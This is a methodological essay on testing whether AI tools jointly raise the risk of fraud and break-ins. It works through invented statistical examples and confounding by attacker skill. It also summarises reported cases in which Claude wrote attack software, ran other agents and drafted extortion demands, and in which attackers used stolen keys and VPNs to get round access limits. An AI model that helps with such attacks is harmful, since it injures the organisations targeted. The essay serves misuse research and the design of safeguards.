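Even if every victim reported the fraud, many would misidentify the AI tools used. A victim who realises that the voice on the phone was synthetic may then check the fraudster's letter for signs of AI too, which a victim who notices nothing has no reason to do.

Suppose criminals make a million attempts in each cell, investigators know this, and the true risks are the additive ones from the previous example. These figures are again invented. Victims have a 50% chance of noticing each tool. The second row of the table assumes they notice the two tools independently, and the third assumes that anyone who notices one tool looks for the other and finds it if it is there.

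| Number of frauds (invented) | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Superadditivity contrast | Excess-risk contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 0 | −100 |
| Victims notice each tool independently | 375 | 175 | 175 | 75 | +100 | −275 |
| Victims who notice one look for the other | 375 | 100 | 100 | 225 | +400 | +25 |

The superadditivity test gives a false positive in both cases. When victims don't notice the AI used in a fraud, the fraud is counted in the cell for neither tool, and the test adds that cell to the contrast. The excess-risk test doesn't use that cell and gives a wrong result only when victims look for a second tool. This is another reason to prefer it when the records depend on what victims noticed.

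The third row assumes that nobody identifies a tool that wasn't used. A suspicious victim might easily make this mistake, since many people write stilted letters without AI. Each one moves a fraud from a single-tool cell to the combined cell, which raises both contrasts by 2. Twenty such mistakes would raise the excess-risk contrast from 25 to 65.

Professional investigators can make the same error if they run a text detector only on cases where they have already found a cloned voice. To avoid it, they would have to check for each tool in every case, including those with no sign of AI.

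### Cases without controls

If the number of attempts is unknown, an investigator might try to do without it. Epidemiologists sometimes use a case-only design, which compares cases with each other and needs no healthy controls. They count the cases in each cell and calculate:

case-only ratio = (both × neither) / (A only × B only)

Write N for the number of attempts in each cell. The number of cases is the number of attempts times the risk, so the ratio equals:

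[R11 × R00 / (R10 × R01)] × [N11 × N00 / (N10 × N01)]

The first bracket, the quantity of interest, compares the combined risk with the risk expected if the two effects multiply, and it equals 1 if they do. The second bracket is an odds ratio that measures how strongly use of one tool is associated with use of the other. It equals 1 if attackers choose the tools independently. The case-only ratio isolates the interaction only when this odds ratio is 1.

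That assumption is often reasonable for a gene and a workplace chemical, because few people choose a job on the basis of their genes. It is much less reasonable for two criminal tools. A seller may offer both in one package, and skilled attackers may be more likely to have each of them. In this invented example, the risks multiply exactly:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
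| Attempts | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Risk | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Successful frauds | 400 | 400 | 600 | 2,400 |

Attackers who use A are twice as likely to use B as not to, and attackers who don't use A are half as likely to use B as not to. Users of one tool therefore have four times the odds of using the other that non-users have. The case-only ratio is (2,400 × 400) / (400 × 600) = 4, entirely because of how attackers choose their tools.

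The ratio also measures interaction on the multiplicative scale, while the two tests use the additive scale. The risks of 10, 20, 20 and 30 are exactly additive, but they give a ratio of 0.75 if people use the two capabilities independently and 3 with the fourfold association. A ratio below 1 doesn't rule out superadditivity, as the smoking and asbestos figures show.

If attackers choose the tools independently and each tool raises the risk, a ratio of 1 or more means the combined risk is at least as high as multiplication predicts, and therefore more than additive. It may still fail the excess-risk test, because that also depends on how much each tool raises the risk, which an investigator can't tell from cases alone.

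The case-only design does not correct for selective reporting either. In the earlier example, the recorded fraud counts of 1, 2, 2 and 9 give a ratio of 2.25, three times the true 0.75. The bias cancels only if the two tools' effects on reporting multiply, for instance if each doubles the reporting rate and both together quadruple it.

An investigator who knew the odds ratio between the tools across all attempts could solve the first problem by dividing by it. But estimating that ratio requires a sample that includes failed attempts, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. Neither existing source could supply the cases anyway, because the incident databases have none without AI and IC3 doesn't record which AI tool a criminal used.

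### A register that could support the tests

The unit of record should be the attempt rather than the complaint. For each attempt, the register would need:

| Field | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI tool | Yes, no or unknown, with a separate answer for each | Fills the four cells, and keeps "unknown" out of the cell for neither |
| Evidence for each answer | Victim's impression, tests on a recording, a seized computer or a company's logs | Lets investigators repeat the tests on the reliable cases |
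| Version of each tool | Name and date, if known | Shows whether attackers with both tools had better versions |
| Outcome | Whether the target replied or paid, how much, and by what date | Includes failures and the stage at which they stopped |
| Campaign | A code linking attempts by the same group | Prevents one gang's habits from passing for a general pattern |
| Target | Size, staff training and whether it confirms payments by telephone | Allows comparisons between similar targets |
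| Source | Complaint, bank, survey or news report | Allows estimates of how reporting differs |

The register would also need a comparison sample drawn at random from all attempts, successful or not, as in case-base sampling. Investigators would have to check for AI use in the same way whether or not the target paid, preferably without knowing the outcome.

Finding these attempts would take several sources, because a company's mail filter catches emails but not telephone calls, and a bank sees only the attempts that reach the payment stage. Researchers could ask a random sample of companies to keep every suspicious invoice and record every call about a payment for a year. The companies' bank records would later reveal the frauds that nobody had suspected.

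The excess-risk test doesn't need many frauds. If the true risks are 20, 20 and 60 per 100,000 for A only, B only and both, the sample-size formula for the biology trial gives about 155,000 attempts per cell. Following that many attempts would be impractical, but they would produce only about 155 successful frauds across the three cells. An investigator could start from those frauds and add about 500 comparison attempts per cell, with little loss of precision. IC3 received nearly 155 AI-related complaints about business email compromise in 2025. The main shortages are of comparison attempts and reliable information about the tools.

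American regulators require self-driving car companies to report specified crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, so the record doesn't depend on a victim's guess about whether a computer was driving. AI companies' logs could similarly show whether AI was used in a fraud, at least for models that run on the companies' own servers. But if one company supplied the letters and another supplied the voice, each would have records of only its own part of the attempt, and someone would have to match them to learn that the same thief had used both.

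## AI-assisted break-ins and the skill of the attacker

AI companies already search their logs for criminals and publish accounts of some of the attacks they stop. Three of Anthropic's accounts describe people who used several AI capabilities together.

In 2025 an unnamed criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extort at least 17 organisations. The victims included healthcare, government and emergency services organisations, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) classifies the case as "vibe hacking". Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that Claude helped with nearly every stage, chose which data to steal, calculated ransoms from the victims' finances and helped write the threats.

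The other two cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. Claude wrote attack software and managed other AI agents, while the activist supplied the political motive, the targets and stolen AI access keys. The activist listed 42 targets and gained access to the internal systems of at least 14.

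A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Hunan, targeted about 50 organisations. Its AI agents searched for software flaws around the clock, while its members developed the system and took over once there was a way in. Two members were undergraduates in computing and communications, and one had been an intern at a security company.

In the 2026 cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

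### What a successful attack leaves open

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Its cases cover only the harm caused with AI. Its view that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is an expert judgement about what attackers could have done without AI. That judgement may well be right, but nobody observed the same attackers working without Claude or with only part of its help.

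When an attacker with two AI capabilities breaks into an organisation, we learn only one of the four outcomes that make up the organisation's response type. Eight of the 16 possible types are consistent with that outcome. Under monotonicity, which means that neither capability ever hinders an attacker, only six types are possible, and five of them are consistent with the break-in. These range from organisations that could have been broken into with neither capability to those that could be broken into only with both.

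A failed attack can be more informative than a successful one. Another group in the 2026 report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and none worked. Under monotonicity, a target that withstands an attacker with both capabilities would also have withstood the same attacker with either one or neither.

The activist's list is useful because it includes failures. It shows a success rate of at least a third, but only for one person using AI. Anthropic also says the report covers its most notable cases rather than typical misuse.

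Investigators can see from logs how an attack happened. If Claude wrote the program that opened the way in, then Claude was part of the actual cause. The attacker might still have written a similar program more slowly, or downloaded one. Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Investigators therefore need to set a time limit before they can say what AI made possible, since a break-in that takes three hours with AI might take three months without it.

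### Skill that looks like compounding

Investigators could have enough records of successes and failures to fill all four cells (neither AI tool, each tool alone, and both) and still wrongly conclude that the tools compound risk. In an invented example, neither tool has any effect. Skilled attackers succeed 20% of the time and unskilled ones 1%, whatever they use. But most of the people with both tools are skilled, so that group could succeed more often because of skill alone.

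| Invented figures | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Superadditivity contrast | Excess-risk contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are skilled | 5% | 10% | 10% | 60% | | |
| Risk, skilled attackers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Risk, unskilled attackers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Risk, everyone | 0.0195 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.124 | +0.0855 | +0.066 |

The pooled figures pass both tests, but the result disappears once the attackers are split by skill. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. With 1,000 attackers in each group, the excess-risk result has a 95% margin of error of only about ±0.025, so the pooled result would look like solid evidence.

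Each pooled risk equals 0.01 plus 0.19 times the share of skilled attackers. The superadditivity contrast is therefore 0.19 × (0.60 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.05), which depends only on how skill is spread over the groups. It is positive when more than 15% of the people with both tools are skilled. The threshold for the excess-risk test is about 25%, so that test offers only a little more protection here.

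Where skill is placed determines which of Berzuini and Dawid's conditions fails. If skill is a hidden part of the context, the hidden context is related to the factors, which their theorem forbids. If skill is left out of the context, that condition has nothing to apply to, but the condition on confounding fails, because an attacker who chose both tools has a better chance of breaking in than one who received them in a lottery. They also prove that if the conditions hold with some hidden variables in the context, they still hold when those variables are dropped, so if the conditions fail without hidden variables, adding some can't make them hold. Measuring skill and comparing people with equal skill fixes both failures in this example.

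Skill here stands for anything that makes attackers both better equipped and more successful, which could include money, free time and determination. Someone determined enough to assemble two tools, for example, may also make more attempts. Anthropic now sees intent, rather than sophistication, as the main difference between state-backed attackers and others.

Attackers can also gain AI tools by breaking in successfully. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole AI access keys from their victims and used the keys to run further attacks. If investigators record every tool an attacker used during a campaign, the record will include some that the attacker gained through earlier success. The record should list what the attacker had before each attempt.

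The bias can also hide compounding. If skilled attackers choose harder targets, the group with both tools may do no better than the other groups even though the tools compound.

#### Does skill still matter?

Some of Anthropic's data might suggest that skill matters little. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse. It reports a correlation of only 0.28 between an account's technical skill and the rest of its risk score, so differences in skill explain about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

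But the score combines intent, the model's contribution and actual or potential harm, so it isn't a success rate. Every account had used AI, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The correlation within that group could be weak even if skilled attackers in general succeed far more often or acquire a second tool more quickly.

### Adjusting for skill

Comparing attackers only with others of the same skill level works well when a yes-or-no measure of skill is the only variable to account for. If investigators also had to account for money, team size and experience, many of the groups would be too small. They can then use weighting, which VanderWeele and Knol describe as modelling how the exposures, rather than the outcome, relate to the other variables.

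Each attacker's weight is one divided by the probability that someone with the same characteristics would be in that attacker's cell. Suppose again that each cell has 1,000 attackers. Of the 850 skilled attackers, 50 have neither tool, so each of those 50 has a weight of 17. Each of the 600 with both tools has a weight of about 1.4. After weighting, 21% of every cell is skilled, all four risks are 5.0%, and the superadditivity contrast is zero.

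Weighting makes the estimate of R00 less precise, because it now depends heavily on those 50 people, about ten of whom succeed. Its 95% margin is about ±2.4 percentage points. If every skilled attacker had at least one tool, there would be nobody to weight. Weighting can also be used on retrospective data, as in the case-control study *Interaction between opium use and cigarette smoking on bladder cancer*.

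#### Errors in measuring skill

Both methods need a good measure of skill. Suppose investigators mislabel one attacker in five, at the same rate in every cell, and then analyse the two labelled groups separately:

| Invented figures | Superadditivity contrast | Excess-risk contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers labelled skilled | +0.079 | +0.036 |
| Attackers labelled unskilled | +0.044 | +0.032 |

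Both groups still pass both tests, even though the tools have no effect. Among people labelled unskilled, 27% of those with both tools are actually skilled, compared with about 1% of those with neither.

Real errors are unlikely to be so even. Guru and colleagues had Claude grade each account's skill from its prompts and use of tools. An unskilled person who pastes in good code from another AI system may get a high grade. If so, the grade partly reflects the tools, and adjusting for it could remove some of the tools' real effect. Anthropic itself warns that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, and attackers' skill becomes harder to judge from their attacks as AI gets better at imitating expertise.

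Measures of skill from before the attacker had the AI tools are safer, such as the Hunan student's internship. Earlier attacks or professional training would also work. Investigators will have this information for few attackers, probably mostly those they have identified by name.

Sometimes an attacker's skill goes into building the tool. In Guru and colleagues' study, the attacker with the highest possible score, from an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, used a range of techniques comparable to that of many medium-risk accounts. The campaign stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages by itself. Someone who can build such a system is probably skilled, but others can now download a public one. Recording both as "has an AI agent" would mix the effect of the agent with the effect of being skilled enough to build it. Comparing only people who downloaded the same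 public version would separate the two better.

### When nobody measured the confounder

An estimate of interaction can be right even when the estimate of a single tool's effect is badly wrong. In another invented example, skilled attackers prefer A, and the choice of B does not depend on skill or on A. Half of the attackers with A are skilled, compared with a tenth of those without it, and again neither tool works. The risk is 0.105 with A and 0.029 without it, whether or not the attacker has B. A seems to more than triple the risk, but the superadditivity contrast is 0.105 − 0.105 − 0.029 + 0.029 = 0, which is correct.

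According to VanderWeele and Knol, if an unmeasured variable confounds only one of the factors, the additive estimate is unbiased provided that the two factors are independent in the population and the unmeasured variable doesn't interact with the other factor on the additive scale.

The last condition can easily fail. If B raises a skilled attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points and does nothing for anyone else, R01 rises to 0.039 and R11 to 0.155. The superadditivity contrast is then 0.040 and the excess-risk contrast 0.011, so the data pass both tests even though A still has no effect on anyone.

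VanderWeele, Mukherjee and Chen point out that, when the exposures are independent, a nonzero interaction estimate still means that either the two factors interact or one of them interacts with the confounder. Here B interacts with skill. But an investigator shouldn't rely on this result if skill influences the choice of both tools. In the central example, with 1,000 attackers in each cell, having A is statistically unrelated to having B, and there is no interaction among A, B and skill. The contrast is still 0.0855, because skill is concentrated among attackers with both tools.

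*Robustness of Measures of Interaction to Unmeasured Confounding* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele, 2012) gives the exact conditions under which an interaction can be recovered despite unmeasured confounding. The independence assumption can be relaxed somewhat, but the estimate is least trustworthy when skilled people collect several tools, which seems the most likely case for break-ins.

### How unequal skill would have to be

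Investigators who can't measure skill can ask how much of it would be needed to explain their result. Suppose they have only the pooled risks from the central example, and guess that 5% of the people with neither tool are skilled and 10% of those with one tool. The bias in the superadditivity contrast is then:

(skilled success rate − unskilled success rate) × (skilled share with both tools − 0.15)

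The table shows the share of people with both tools who would have to be skilled to reduce each contrast to zero. The result of the excess-risk test depends on which mix of attackers the risks are calculated for, so the last column adjusts every cell to 5% skilled attackers.

| Advantage of skilled attackers | Superadditivity reduced to zero | Excess risk reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Impossible | 81% |
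| 15 points | 72% | 59% |
| 19 points | 60% | 50% |
| 25 points | 49% | 41% |

If skill added only 10 points, it couldn't explain the whole superadditivity result. At 19 points, the true figure in the example, a skilled share of 60% explains all of it. The investigators still don't know whether the share is 60%, but they now have a specific question that arrest records or seized computers might help answer.

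Mathur, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *E-values for effect heterogeneity and approximations for causal interaction*, work out how much confounding it would take to make the effect of one factor, here A, look different with and without B. They measure confounding with two ratios: how many times as likely skilled people are to succeed as unskilled people, and how many times as common a given skill level is among A users as among non-users. They take each ratio separately for people with and without B, which gives four figures. The E-value is a single number, the level that at least one of the four must reach to explain the difference away.

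For the central example, with cells of equal size, their formula for the additive scale gives an E-value of about 4.4. If skill can only exaggerate A's effect, the same reasoning gives about 7.

In a study of education and dementia, Mathur and colleagues got E-values of 3.1 and, assuming that confounding worked in the same direction for both sexes, 6.4. They thought confounding that strong might be somewhat implausible, given the study's existing adjustments. That judgement doesn't carry over to attackers. In the example, skill is six times as common among people with both A and B as among people with B alone, and it multiplies the chance of success by 20. A professional and a beginner may easily differ that much.

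An E-value describes worst-case confounding, so actual confounding of that strength might not explain the whole result. It also doesn't account for measurement error or selective reporting, and the method treats only one of the two factors as confounded.

### Natural experiments

Outside events sometimes change who can use a tool, for reasons unrelated to any attacker's skill. Three kinds of event look promising.

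| Event | What it shifts | What attackers could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a new model | The quality of AI help, usually for several tasks at once | Older models, rival models, public attack software |
| A company offers a model only in some countries | Who can sign up for it | VPNs, resellers, stolen access keys |
| Anthropic withdraws two models from 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Access to its two most advanced models | Its other models, rival models |

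To measure the effect of a model's release, investigators should compare all attacks before and after the release date, rather than adopters with non-adopters, because skilled people may adopt first. But other things change at the same time, including the models available to defenders. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study year, and they accept that better detection may have contributed.

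Regional limits are easy to get around. Anthropic describes influence operators who used VPNs, foreign phone numbers and third-party services to hide their location. One group of resellers sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, so even the attackers may not know which model they used. Since break-ins cross borders, the number of victims in a country is weak evidence of which tools are available to attackers living there.

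The withdrawal has the clearest dates. According to an October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, the US Commerce Department forced it through export controls, so attackers' behaviour did not determine who lost access. But it lasted only 19 days, which is shorter than the French-speaking activist's month-long campaign using stolen keys, and victims may not be able to date a break-in that precisely. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's 2026 report used its Fable or Mythos models. If those were the models withdrawn, the known attackers lost nothing they were using, and any fall in break-ins during those weeks probably had another cause.

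A general-purpose model also supplies both capabilities at once. In the 2025 extortion campaign, Claude helped with both the break-ins and the ransom demands. Taking such a model away from someone with no substitute removes both capabilities together. Comparing risk with and without the model therefore estimates R11 − R00, but not R10 or R01, the risks with only one capability.

#### Shifting only one factor

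Even if an event changed access to only one tool and nobody found a substitute, that wouldn't be enough to show that the two tools compound risk. In the example where B helps only skilled attackers, access to B is as good as random, so its measured effect is free of confounding. B adds 5 percentage points for people who have A and 1 point for people who don't. Both figures are correct, but the difference between them is due to skill, and withdrawing A would prevent no break-ins.

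VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a trial that assigns housing to homeless adults at random and finds that it helps those with jobs more. The finding is useful for deciding whom to house first, but it doesn't show that finding jobs for the others would make housing work better for them. The difference may be due to mental health, which is associated with employment. VanderWeele reserves the word "interaction" for the effects of two interventions, and calls a difference in one intervention's effect between groups "effect modification". A company could use the 5 points and 1 point in the same way, to decide whose access to B to restrict first. To learn whether A and B act jointly, investigators must also account for whatever influences the choice of A.

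Investigators could look for separate events that change access to each tool. If one country had both tools, one had only A, one had only B and one had neither, they could compare all four combinations. But the countries would also differ in policing, wages and computer security, so investigators would need many countries, or changes in access at different times.

Safeguards may offer a better way to test whether two capabilities compound risk. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now block some requests as they arrive, including those for developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. A filter can remove one capability and leave the others in place. If a company already planned to phase in two new filters, it could randomly choose which accounts got each one first. For a few weeks, some accounts would have both filters, some only one and some neither.

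Blocked attackers might move to a competitor, and the company would have to accept leaving some accounts unfiltered for longer than others. It would also need reports from victims, because its logs may show what an attacker asked for but not whether the attack worked.
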